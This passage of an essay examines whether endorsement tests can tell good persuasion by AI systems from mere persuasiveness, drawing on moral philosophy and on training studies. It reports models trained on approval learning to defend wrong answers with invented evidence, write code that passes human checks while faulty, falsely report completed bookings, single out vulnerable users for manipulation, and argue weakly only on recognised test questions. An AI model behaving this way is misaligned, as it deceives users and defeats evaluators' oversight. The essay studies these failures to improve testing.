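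| Position | What makes a value judgement correct | Can ideal endorsement be wrong? | What an actual endorsement tells a tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal adviser (Brandt, Railton, Smith) | An informed, rational version of the person would endorse it | No | Roughly what the standard is, if conditions are close to ideal |
| Constructivism (Street) | It withstands scrutiny from her other values | No, if the scrutiny is complete | Whether the view fits her values, including any the persuader gave her |
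| Realism | Facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes | Yes | Only as much as the truth advantage allows |

Under all of these positions, it is not enough that the woman still approves of her new will after a month. Even the ideal-adviser view requires that she would approve of it in conditions no tester can arrange.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Those conditions may not even be well defined. Velleman objected to Brandt that the same facts can be represented in different ways, and that the representation affects what a person wants. Suppose the woman learns that a disease will kill a million children in the 2290s. She could picture one of those children, study a chart of the deaths, or compare the number with the billions who survive. All of these are accurate and could be vivid, but they may leave her wanting different things. An instruction to represent the facts vividly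 doesn't determine which one she should use.

She could try to consider every representation, but she would still have to decide how much weight to give each one. The philosophers who preferred one rescue plan when they read about deaths and another when they read about lives saved had the same facts both times. Learning more about the disaster would not help them decide which wording should count for more.

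Rosati (1995) raises a different difficulty, about comparing whole lives. She describes theories like Railton's as trying to lift people out of their limited perspectives into a "bird's-eye perspective" on all the lives they might lead, and she doubts that any one person could take in so much. For example, a person might need faith to appreciate a life of religious devotion from the inside, but need to lack it to appreciate a life of cheerful scepticism.

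In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) called the whole approach unworkable. In one of his examples, an adviser who has already experienced many possible kisses can't experience another as a first kiss. She could have her memory wiped before trying each life, but then she couldn't compare them at the end. If she got her memories back, she would see each life from a perspective that nobody living it has.

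Even if such an adviser could exist, the woman might wonder why she should follow the advice. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati assumes that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. The more the adviser has to change to appreciate every life, the weaker that connection may become. Rosati also objects that these theories identify a person with her present motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that her ideals can count among her motives. The theory could then include the woman's wish to be less partial to her own family, but it wouldn't determine whether that ideal should override her partiality.

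### Why correct a desire before trusting it?

Enoch asks why these theorists idealise at all. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains Enoch's argument with the example of a watch. Changing the battery makes sense because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a new battery couldn't make the watch more accurate. Likewise, if wanting something makes it good, it is unclear why anyone should correct the wants first. Choosing the corrections that give plausible answers would be ad hoc, since the theorist would need some other way of knowing which answers are plausible.

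Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not for the thing itself. Someone may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they would make each other miserable. She wants the marriage she imagines. Sobel compares correcting such desires to a careful ice cream tasting, in which the organisers vary the order of the flavours and have people cleanse their palates. The organisers only want each person to respond to how the ice cream really tastes, and they don't need to know anyone's favourite beforehand. Enoch was not persuaded, and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

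Sobel's reply seems to justify correcting misinformation. If an AI system tells the woman that her bequest will fund vaccines when it will mostly pay for conferences, she is approving something that won't happen. A tester can correct that without any theory of value. But she might know exactly what each charity does and still be unsure how much people in 2300 should count. Unlike the taster, whose existing palate determines her answer once she has tasted the ice cream, the woman may have several conflicting convictions and no settled way of choosing among them.

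The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates this with an imaginary robot programmed to maximise paperclips. Its goal is already fixed, so more information would only help it make paperclips. People's values are much messier, so an idealising procedure has to resolve conflicts among those values as well as correct factual mistakes. Carlsmith had been attracted to the idea that people should value what their idealised selves would value. He came to doubt that it could supply an authoritative standard, partly because different reasonable procedures might turn the same person into idealised selves with different values.

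### Two reasonable procedures with opposite results

Suppose the woman now has to choose between two foundations. One aims for a small future population that is very well off, and the other for the largest possible population whose lives are worth living. She compares three worlds, using a scale of well-being on which any life above 0 is worth living.

| World | Population and well-being | Total well-being, in billions | Average |
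|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 80 | 800 | 80 |
| A+ | 10 billion people at 81 and 9,990 billion at 0.9 | 9,801 | 0.98 |
| Z | 10,000 billion people at 1 | 10,000 | 1 |

On Monday she might begin with principles. Before looking at the worlds, she writes down three that seem hard to deny:

- Making everyone in a world better off, and adding people whose lives are worth living, does not make it worse.
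- If the number of people stays the same, a change that raises average well-being and removes all inequality makes a world better.
- If Z is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then Z is better than A.

Going from A to A+ makes all 10 billion people better off and adds others whose lives are worth living, so A+ is at least as good. Going from A+ to Z raises the average from 0.98 to 1 and makes everyone equal, so Z is better still. She concludes that Z is better than A. This shocks her, but she reminds herself that nobody can picture ten trillion people and that her shock may be a poor guide. She leaves her money to the foundation that wants a large population.

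Suppose that on Monday she had begun with the worlds instead. She feels very sure that A, where everyone flourishes, is better than Z, where everyone's life is barely worth living. When she later reads the three principles and sees that they imply the opposite, she rejects the one about adding people. It had sounded harmless only because she hadn't considered adding trillions of people with dreary lives. She gives her money to the other foundation.

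This is a simplified version of a problem made famous by Derek Parfit, who called the conclusion that Z is better "repugnant". The woman would have the same facts and arguments whichever way she began, and would end with consistent views. But when a principle conflicted with her verdict about a case, she would give up the principle if she began one way and the verdict if she began the other. She can defend either choice, since intuitions about enormous numbers may be unreliable, and so may principles that someone accepts before seeing what they imply.

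She could instead consider everything together and keep whatever she is most confident of. But her confidence in a principle may depend on whether she had committed to it before she saw world Z. Carlsmith points out that aiming for reflective equilibrium doesn't tell her how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition.

### Choosing the procedure

One solution is to let her choose the procedure. This respects her, but she may be as torn about procedures as she was about populations. She might also choose badly, with nothing left to correct the mistake. For example, if someone prefers to settle his beliefs early and avoid disturbing evidence, his ideal self would never learn much.

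She can't simply use the procedure her idealised self would choose, because she would need a procedure to work out who that self is. Carlsmith compares this to electing the best voting system by using the best voting system. It also isn't enough that a procedure produces someone who approves of it, and endorsement tests face the same objection. If brainwashing turned the woman into a paperclip maximiser, she might well say it had shown her the truth.

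A defender of idealised values can hope that the procedures converge, so that enough time and arguments would lead the woman to the same answer about A and Z wherever she started. Nobody has shown this, but disagreement after an afternoon's reflection might not last. The defender can also tolerate some disagreement. Almost none of the woman's plausible idealised selves would want to fund torture for entertainment, so if an AI system talked her into it, she would be mistaken by the standard of nearly any reasonable procedure. The tests could catch errors like that while leaving the choice between A and Z open.

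Carlsmith thinks that people sometimes have to create their values by choosing, because no hypothetical self has already settled the question. He holds that even if every procedure led to the same idealised self, a person could decide not to follow it. On this view, the woman could treat a prediction of what she would think after a thousand years as advice, and an AI system that presented it as her true values would be overstating the prediction's authority.

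### What it would mean to say that an AI misled her

Suppose an AI system guides the woman through the principles first. It says nothing false, and she leaves her money to the foundation that wants a large population.

If realism is true and A is better than Z, the system has led the woman to a false conclusion, though perhaps only as a teacher does when passing on an honest error. The same is true if Smith is right that fully rational people would converge, and A is what they would converge on. On Street's view, whether she has made a mistake depends on whether her other values give priority to her convictions about cases. If they do, she is mistaken by her own standards.

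But suppose that neither her own values nor anything beyond them settles the matter. Then there is no right answer about populations, so the AI system can't have led her away from it. It has influenced which of two defensible positions she holds. That is a serious kind of power, but it seems wrong to say she was misled if she knew that other ways of reflecting were available.

If she didn't know, the system may have misled her about something else, by leading her to believe that careful reflection leads to Z when it does so only from one starting point. This belief is false on every theory considered here, and a tester can check it by varying the order between groups, as in a rebuttal test.

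The system's reason for choosing an order also matters. If it began with the principles only because the large-population foundation was paying for it, the woman should at least hear the case for beginning somewhere else, regardless of whether A or Z is better.

Carlsmith discusses a more general sign of bad influence, which is that the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. A speaker who could convince anyone of anything deserves little trust. But people would also have grown attached to a different home town if they had been born there, and most don't regard their attachment to their own as brainwashing. The sign can also be absent when something is wrong. A novel might turn altruists into egoists because of what it says, without containing any falsehoods. Its readers would think they had understood something, even though their earlier selves might see the change as corruption.

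### Legitimate and illegitimate changes of value

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, calls the broader difficulty the "value change problem". People's values change over their lives, and many of these changes are welcome, but some ways of changing a person's values are illegitimate. AI systems are increasingly able to influence such changes, so their designers should avoid causing illegitimate ones and leave room for legitimate ones. Ammann proposes judging a change's legitimacy by how far the person herself directs it.

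Someone who takes up the cello because she hopes to learn to love chamber music is directing a change in her own values. That is different from a recommender system gradually narrowing her tastes because predictable users are easier to serve. Ammann worries that systems built to predict what people want may end up shaping it. Such a prediction can come true even if the system has learned nothing about what the user would otherwise have wanted.

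Ammann also worries that an AI system could stop people's values from developing. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse", in which an explicit measure crowds out the richer values it was meant to represent. A school that tracks grade averages, for example, may stop noticing curiosity. Ammann extends this to AI systems that pursue explicit measures more efficiently than people do. A human recruiter might meet an unusual applicant and realise that the firm had been looking for the wrong qualities. An AI system that screens applications against fixed criteria would reject the applicant, and the firm would never discover its mistake. An assistant that suggests hobbies to fit a man's existing tastes could similarly keep those tastes from developing.

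Ammann argues that this can be a harm even if the man is perfectly happy, because a society that prevented people from exploring new ways of life would restrict their freedom to shape their own lives. She also uses John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds. This argument doesn't require anyone to know which values are right, and it is strongest when nobody does.

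One could object that people don't want their deepest values to change, and that an apparent change of values is usually a better understanding of how to serve them. This may be true of someone who gives up a career she pursued for her parents' approval. But it is hard to apply to the woman with the two foundations, who had no deep and settled view about population size.

An endorsement test would usually miss a blocked change of mind, because it measures whether a person approves of a change that has already happened. The man with the assistant has no new view to approve or reject. Judging every change by a person's earlier values would make this problem worse, since an AI system could then pass most easily by leaving the person unchanged.

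Testers can apply part of Ammann's distinction without deciding whether A or Z is better. They can ask whether the system lied, whether it told the woman about other ways of reflecting, whether she chose among them, and whether she could easily stop or consult someone else. The answers don't depend on which view the system led her to. So if it hid the alternatives to serve a client, a tester could object to its influence without an opinion on population ethics.

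Other parts are harder to apply neutrally. Any assistant leaves out nearly everything it could say, and a tester must decide which omissions block a legitimate change. Most people would be more troubled by an assistant that never mentioned vegetarianism than by one that never mentioned the case for cruelty, largely because of what they think is worth considering. Checking whether the assistant answers fairly when the user raises a subject helps, but the user may not know what to ask.

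Self-direction is also a matter of degree. Parents and teachers direct much of what a child comes to value, and a tester needs some view of good upbringing to say when they have gone too far. A persuader might also change how much someone cares about directing her own life, which is a version of the problem Christman faced. And caring about self-direction is itself a value. A nun who has promised obedience may think the best changes in her came from letting others guide her. Ammann can reply that she chose to promise obedience. That reply works if she chose freely and can still leave.

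So a tester can use the distinction without knowing what people owe to future generations, as long as she is willing to defend the importance of self-direction. She learns whether the change was the person's own, but if the realists are right, the woman could direct every step of her reflection and still leave her money to the wrong foundation.

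## Do endorsement tests end up measuring persuasiveness?

Suppose the charity that wants the woman's bequest builds a thousand versions of its AI system and keeps the one whose users most often stand by their new wills after waiting a month, reading a disclosure and hearing the other side. This selects for whatever makes users stand by their wills, and good arguments are only one way to do that. The staff may still choose this method in good faith, since those steps ought to lead people to reject bad arguments.

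The collapse objection turns this worry into an argument with four premises:

1. When no outcome will arrive, the verdict depends only on the messages a person has received and how she responds to them.
2. The persuader writes those messages or influences them.
3. The developer keeps the version of the persuader that gets the best verdicts.
4. A message can get a good verdict whether or not its conclusion is right.

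Premises 1 to 3 imply that a system selected for good verdicts is selected for messages that produce them. This would be harmless if only correct messages could produce good verdicts, but under premise 4, incorrect ones can too. If all four premises are true, a developer who announces that 95% of users endorse their new opinions has mostly told us how persuasive the system is.

People who believe in a truth advantage reject premise 4, or say that correct messages get good verdicts so much more often that the exceptions hardly matter. Anyone who thinks a value is correct because people would endorse it on reflection also rejects premise 4. Those who want persuaders to compete reject premise 2, since no single persuader would then control what the listener hears. Premise 3 is false if the tester never uses the results to improve the system, and premise 1 is false if there is evidence from outside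 the conversation.

### How much a good verdict can still reveal

Endorsement tests can carry information about correctness, because people don't always endorse wrong views as often as right ones. After the debates about COVID-19, unsure judges changed wrong answers much more often than right ones, and Costello and colleagues found that forbidding false claims gave the truth an advantage. The strong version of the objection, that the tests carry no such information, is therefore false as a general claim, but it might still be true of a particular persuader on a particular question.

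The weak version says that a good verdict carries some information, but less as persuaders improve or train on the test. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose people's endorsement of an argument gives it a score with two parts:

score = merit + force.

Merit is how strongly the argument supports its conclusion, and force is everything else that moves people, such as charm or sheer length. Let the two be independent and normally distributed across arguments, each with a mean of zero. Merit has a standard deviation of 1 and force has a standard deviation of *τ*. The average merit of arguments with a given score is then

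score × 1 / (1 + *τ*²),

because each part accounts for a share of the score equal to its share of the variance. These values of *τ* are invented:

| | Standard deviation of force | Merit's average share of a high score | Chance that the higher-scoring of two arguments has more merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader alone | 2 | 20% | 65% |
| Same persuader, after a rebuttal | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| Stronger persuader alone | 4 | 6% | 58% |

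A coin toss would pick the better of two arguments half the time, so the test is informative in every row. The rebuttal improves it a lot. But if a rebuttal also halved the stronger persuader's force, merit's share would only return to 20%, its level for the weaker persuader without a rebuttal.

The model simplifies by assuming that merit and force add up, and that neither takes extreme values more often than a normal distribution allows. If a few arguments had enormous force, they would rank at the top whatever their merit. The model also holds the spread of merit fixed, but a stronger persuader may find better evidence as well as better phrasing. If the standard deviations of merit and force both doubled, merit's share would stay at 20%, so the weak version holds only if the spread of force grows faster than the spread of merit.

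Independence matters most. If merit and force have a correlation of *c*, merit's share becomes

(1 + *cτ*) / (1 + 2*cτ* + *τ*²).

When *τ* is 2, a correlation of 0.5 raises the share from 20% to 29%, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to zero, which is the strong version of the objection. At correlations below −0.5, higher-scoring arguments are worse on average. The share reaches zero when the correlation *c* is −1/*τ*, so for the stronger persuader (*τ* = 4), a correlation of −0.25 is enough.

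The correlation between merit and persuasiveness could plausibly be positive or negative. In Carro and colleagues' debates about moral dilemmas, AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. If models' beliefs tend to be right, that would make the correlation positive. It could be negative if a persuader has only 300 words and must use them for either evidence or flattery. On a question about future generations, nobody can measure merit well enough to find out which is true.

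### Monitoring a system and training it

An endorsement test is more trustworthy for monitoring a system than as a reward for training it. Running the test once on a finished system doesn't select for force, but using the scores to choose among versions does. Suppose a developer keeps the best-scoring of 100 arguments, with *τ* at 2. On average, that argument scores 5.6 points above the mean, of which 1.1 points are merit and 4.5 are force. Selection has improved the argument, but someone who took the whole rise as improvement would overestimate it fivefold. Training repeats this selection many times and can also teach the system new ways to be forceful.

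Researchers can see this happen on questions with known answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models to win approval for their answers about long passages and for their computer programs. The rewards came from automatic stand-ins for human approval. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely raised correctness. People approved 41% of one question-answering model's wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtle fallacies.

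These judges had little time, and a month of reflection would probably catch some of the tricks. But a developer who rewarded approval after a month would select for anything that survives that long, including any remaining tricks. An experiment with programming shows how closely a system can fit its test. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people usually check a program with a few simple cases, so the researchers rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed the checks people devised.

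Training on approval doesn't always make things worse, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. Let *g* be any trait of an answer, *r* the reward and *β* the strength of training. When *β* is small, training changes the average of *g* by approximately

*β* × Cov(*g*, *r*),

where the covariance is taken over the answers the model would have given before training. A trait becomes more common if high-reward answers already tend to have it. Taking merit as the trait and the endorsement score as the reward, the covariance in the earlier model is 1 + *cτ*. Training therefore improves arguments as long as *c* is above −1/*τ*, the same point at which the test stops being informative.

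Shapira and colleagues applied this to questions in which a user states a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models, which predict the answers people prefer. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the top-scoring answer from a larger pool made agreement more common on those questions and correction more common on the rest.

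So the same reward pushed the system towards the truth on most questions and away from it on a large minority. The researchers could sort the questions because they knew the answers. They also propose penalizing a model for agreeing with a false belief, which again requires knowing that the belief is false. A developer training a system to discuss the claims of people in 2300 would not know which way her reward pushed or when to apply the penalty.

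### What training on user approval has produced

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed, and to encourage drug use and violence among users who rewarded it for this. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such behaviour, it learned to recognise them from hints in their background and treated everyone else normally.

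Language models played these users, and the researchers wrote the hints, for example by describing the 2% as gullible. A real chatbot would find it harder to identify such people. Still, the result shows that an average can hide the manipulation of a few users. A tester who sampled 50 users might meet only one who was vulnerable, and the overall endorsement rate would look excellent. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained models often scored no worse than before. When the researchers used another AI model to filter manipulative conversations out of the training data, the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation.

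Ratings from real users are less alarming but show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, users who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs from Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than average. Users whose conversations showed that they had acted against their own values gave one less often, probably because many of them had expressed regret. Harm therefore lowered ratings only when users noticed it.

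The same researchers tested a preference model, the kind of model that supplies rewards in training. They used it to choose among up to 32 replies to prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement. Choosing from more replies barely changed the rate of this behaviour. The model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which makes it a better guide than raw approval, but it still did little to discourage the behaviour.

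Rewarding approval may also get too much of the blame for flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through the training stages of fully open models and attributes most of it to the stages before preference training, in which models learn from ordinary text and example answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier studies disagree about whether models are sycophantic before preference training, but that agreement with the user is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. These findings are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' account, in which training amplifies a tendency the model already has. But they mean that a model might still flatter users even if its developer stopped rewarding approval.

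These studies all use facts, bookings or recognisable harms to decide what counts as worse. Training on moral questions is harder to assess, and the closest evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) took 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels and had a small language model write competing arguments about each. The model then judged its own arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the winners. Before training, the model was a reasonably good judge. When it gave a consistent answer about two arguments written by people, it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time.

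The trained model became more decisive. It used "must" and "should" more often, and on difficult dilemmas it changed its verdict in only 6.6% of cases when the researchers reversed the order of the options, down from 14.3%. But its judgement didn't improve on any of three other measures:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with whoever was telling the story, from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
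| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Matched a fable to its moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |

A tester who checked only for order effects would have recorded a great success. The researchers trained one small model, once for each set-up, and used it as its own judge, so a larger model or a human judge might give better results. The fables also have agreed morals, while the woman's question has no agreed answer. Still, rewarding arguments for seeming good changed how the model argued without measurably improving its judgement.

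### Which self's approval counts

When a persuader can change what someone wants, even that person's sincere, well-informed approval leaves open which of her successive selves an AI system should try to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked this question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, each action by the system can change both the world and the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. She can rate the same action differently in different states.

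In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates this and rates it −100. Once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates it +100. If the system shows him conspiracy theories three times in a row, the totals are:

| Whose ratings count | First time | Second time | Third time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
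| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

Leaving Bob alone is the better policy only if his original ratings count. If his final ratings count, converting him is better even when the system can act only once, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion. Carroll and colleagues say that judging by the final self gives the system "carte blanche" to influence people. They suggest that ordinary RLHF is similar, because people rate an answer after reading it.

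An endorsement test that asks the woman about her will a month later also relies on the judgment of her final self. Paul and Sunstein argued that a person who has been nudged may thank whoever steered her, whichever way she was steered. Carroll and colleagues add that training a system to earn those thanks creates an incentive to steer people towards the preferences that are easiest to satisfy.

A longer delay before the verdict catches influence that people come to regret, but it also gives a trained persuader more time to benefit from influence they come to like. Clickbait attracts attention at first but loses trust later, so a system rewarded over a longer period has more incentive to avoid it. Changing someone's values, however, may take effort at first and then bring approval for years. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences.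 They prove that a system that maximises the ratings she gives at each moment will change her preferences if her average ratings after the change would be high enough and the system's time horizon is long enough.

Relying on the original self also causes problems. If a man starts out with unhealthy habits of thought and endorses them, a therapy chatbot that defers to his original self would protect those habits. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system serving his original self would make him miserable by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there.

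Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. One uses the preferences a person would have developed without the system, which doesn't hold her to her original views but gives the system no credit for helping her develop better ones. Another uses a single privileged set of preferences, such as those of an idealised self, which again raises the question of who that self is. Their most cautious rule allows an action only if every self the system could bring about would find the result at least as good as inaction. Under this rule, the system has to leave Bob alone, and it would also have to leave the woman's will alone if her original self objected to the change, however good the argument for it.

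Every rule they consider either permits influence that seems wrong or forbids too much. They also point out that Bob's numbers would be exactly the same in a different story where the change seems good for him, so a tester couldn't tell from the ratings whether he had been corrupted or educated.

### Whether competition restores the truth

Competition between persuaders is a promising reply because it attacks premise 2, the persuader's control over the messages. Its effect in the merit-and-force model depends on how evenly matched the rivals are. Suppose each side presents one argument and the listener goes by the difference in their scores. If the two arguments' forces are independent, merit's share of that difference is the same 20% as before, with *τ* at 2. If the forces have a correlation of *k*, the share is

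1 / (1 + *τ*²(1 − *k*)),

which is 50% when *k* is 0.75 and 100% when the two forces always match and cancel out. Competition therefore works by making force equal. This is a good reason to have copies of one model argue opposite sides, although copies share blind spots. Even copies won't be evenly matched if one conclusion is easier to sell, as a conclusion that flatters the listener may be.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) offers some support. Its researchers selected AI debaters only for how often they won, and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. The paper describes this as relatively weak evidence that the best possible debaters would lead judges to the truth. The result is still an exception to the pattern Wen and colleagues found.

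Competition without rebuttals looks much worse. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. A simulated audience chose between two messages at a time, and the models learned from the winners. Support for the trained models rose by a few percentage points at most in sales and elections, and by up to 7.5 points on social media. Harmful content, such as false claims about a product, became more common in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was one model that spread less disinformation on social media after training.

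The abstract reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, which is less dramatic but still a serious change for a gain in popularity. The audience saw only the two messages, and neither writer could expose the other's lies, so the experiment is weak evidence about debate. It does show that giving people a choice of persuaders isn't enough to prevent disinformation.

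Rebuttals don't always help either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) finds that, in a system where several AI judges debate before deciding, the debate can make their decisions less robust. The paper suggests that a judge with better rhetoric may win over one with better judgement, or that all the judges may organise the discussion around whichever argument came first. If so, a decision reached by several speakers can still reflect the persuasiveness of one. In the model, competition would work best between equally skilled opponents who can answer each other's claims, with a listener who can check some of the answers herself.

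### When endorsement is all there is to get right

Some theories hold that the woman's values are correct because she would endorse them after ideal reflection. If so, the complaint that a test measures endorsement has no force for a view she would endorse under every reasonable procedure. A persuader that led her to such a view would have led her to the right answer, even if its developer cared only about approval.

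But her actual verdict, *e*, can still differ from her ideal one, *e*\*. The model still applies if merit means whatever would still move her under ideal conditions, and force means whatever moves her only under actual ones, such as tiredness or a friend's approval. Training on *e* still rewards both, so it gives the system an incentive to find arguments that would survive a month and one rebuttal but fail under ideal reflection.

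If different reasonable procedures instead lead to different answers, as they did with the two populations, selection for approval would favour whichever answer is easier to persuade people to accept. If millions of people used the same system, they might all settle on that answer, even though reflection alone would have left them divided.

### An input the persuader can't influence

To avoid collapse, a test needs at least one input that the persuader can't influence. Call it *x*, so that the verdict is

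*e* = *f*(*a*, *r*, *x*).

Besides being independent, *x* must depend on *w*, the truth of the matter or the standard at issue, as an outcome does. A coin toss is independent but provides no information about *w*. *x* can still be useful if it is much less decisive than an outcome. Suppose a tester has a rough measurement of an argument's merit, with an error whose standard deviation is 2. By itself, this removes 20% of her uncertainty about merit (measured as variance), just as the endorsement score does when *τ* is 2. If a stronger persuader raises *τ* to 4, the score alone removes only 6%, while the measurement still removes 20%, however strong the persuader becomes.

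A persuader that can't change *x* may still change how the woman interprets it, for example by convincing her beforehand that anyone who disagrees is biased. The tester should therefore record *x* separately and compare it with her verdict, rather than relying on her to weigh it properly. If the developer uses the test for training, *x* has to count in the reward, or training will continue to favour messages people approve of.

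## What evidence can the persuader not shape?

To find evidence the persuader can't shape, a tester can use questions whose answers she already knows, examine how a person's beliefs fit together, and check the separate facts and inferences in an argument. A persuader can't change an established answer or make wrong arithmetic correct. But it may find ways around each of these checks, and all of them work better for facts than for values.

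### Trying the persuader on questions with known answers

Suppose a tester wants to know how much an endorsement is worth. She collects several hundred questions whose answers she knows and her participants don't. A coin toss decides whether the AI system argues for the right answer or a wrong one, and everyone it persuades then goes through the same endorsement test. At the end, 70% of the people persuaded of a correct conclusion still endorse it, compared with 50% of those persuaded of an incorrect one. The likelihood ratio is

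0.70 / 0.50 = 1.4,

so an endorsement multiplies the odds that a view is correct by 1.4. If the tester began at even odds, she should now be about 58% confident (1.4/2.4). A rejection tells her slightly more, because it multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 and takes her down to 38%.

With 200 people in each group, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.2 to 1.65, which corresponds to 54% to 62% confidence. The uncertainty is larger if those people share only ten questions, because one unusually convincing wrong answer could mislead nearly everyone who sees it. Adding questions is therefore better than adding people.

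Historians have found a way to check interpretations against evidence that participants have not seen. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes tournaments in which organisers collect recently released documents, describe the background and ask experts to predict what the documents show. Historical interpretations often imply such predictions. At least one historian concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States stopped mattering in 1940, but archives later showed that they remained a source of tension for decades. An AI system could argue for or against a claim like that before participants see the documents.

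The answers have to stay hidden from the AI system too. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* describes a set of past events for testing forecasters. The set works only for models whose training ended before October 2025. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, showed signs of already knowing the answers. A tester would need a steady supply of new questions, or files that nobody has opened yet.

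### Whether the result carries over

The ratio of 1.4 was measured on questions that someone could settle. Applying it to a question about what people owe to those living in 2300 assumes that wrong answers fail the endorsement test as often there. This is a version of the truth advantage, and there is reason to doubt it, because moral questions have no equivalent of the journal articles that helped judges in the COVID-19 debates. If wrong moral views survived the test as often as right ones, the ratio would be 1 and an endorsement would be no evidence that a view is right, however carefully the tester had measured the 1.4.

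A good record on one subject may not carry over to another, even when both are factual. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 resolved questions from its existential risk tournament. Superforecasters had earned their title on other questions, but they gave probabilities of only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models later reached on three benchmarks. Specialists gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. All three results reflect the same fast progress in AI, so they are closer to one independent piece of evidence than to three.

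A persuader that recognises the test questions would do more damage. It could argue half-heartedly for wrong answers during the test and then argue as well as it can for anything in ordinary use:

| | Correct views endorsed | Incorrect views endorsed | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the test | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 78% |
| In ordinary use | 70% | 70% | 1 | 50% |

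A developer who keeps whichever version scores best on the test will favour this behaviour if it ever appears, even if the system isn't plotting anything. Test questions may contain giveaways, like the background hints that let one chatbot single out the users it could manipulate.

Testers can reduce the risk by mixing test questions into ordinary conversations and never using the scores for training. This is easiest when the test questions look like the real ones. A forecast for next month can look much like a forecast for 2200, but a question about an archive's contents looks little like a question about how to weigh future generations against neighbours.

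### Rerunning history

Archives can't show what would have happened if events had gone differently, but a researcher can rerun a computer simulation under different conditions. IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, used this idea in a programme called FOCUS, which had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. Analysts who review a failure often decide that a different method would have prevented it, and these verdicts can become official practice. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, written while the programme was running, notes that there had been little research on whether such verdicts are accurate.

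IARPA reports that the programme made analysts better at learning from the past, though this is the funder's own assessment. *Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar project in which the defence research agency DARPA built four simulated societies with hidden causes. Teams of scientists had to discover the causes, predict what would happen next and recommend policies.

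*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight. Forecasters read a report on the game at turn 60 and predict events between turns 90 and 270. To score a "what if" question, the researchers copy the saved game, make one change, such as adding 500 gold to a civilisation's treasury, and let the game continue. A tester could have an AI system argue that the gold would, or wouldn't, have produced more cities, run the endorsement test, and then check what happened in the altered game. One rerun might mislead her by chance, so she could do as Lee and colleagues suggest and continue from the same position many times, using the frequency of each outcome.

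They also provide a rough measure of transfer. Across 30 language models, accuracy in Freeciv had a rank correlation of 0.43 with accuracy on real-world questions. Its correlation with a general index of model ability was slightly stronger, at 0.48, so accuracy in the game may mostly reflect general ability. The computer-controlled civilisations follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not transfer to worlds with adaptive, human-like opponents. The rate at which people recognise that a persuader is misleading them might transfer even less well.

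For real counterfactuals, a tester can at least ask whether the claim is well constructed. Tetlock and Belkin (1996) proposed six criteria for this in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*. The table applies them to the claim that the railway money would have done more good in local transport.

| Criterion | What the claim needs |
|---|---|
| Clarity | It says which services the money would have bought, and changes one cause at a time |
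| Cotenability | Its assumptions are compatible with each other and with the imagined change |
| Minimal rewrite | It alters few established facts: a different budget decision, not a different century of town planning |
| Theoretical consistency | It fits what economists know about how people choose to travel |
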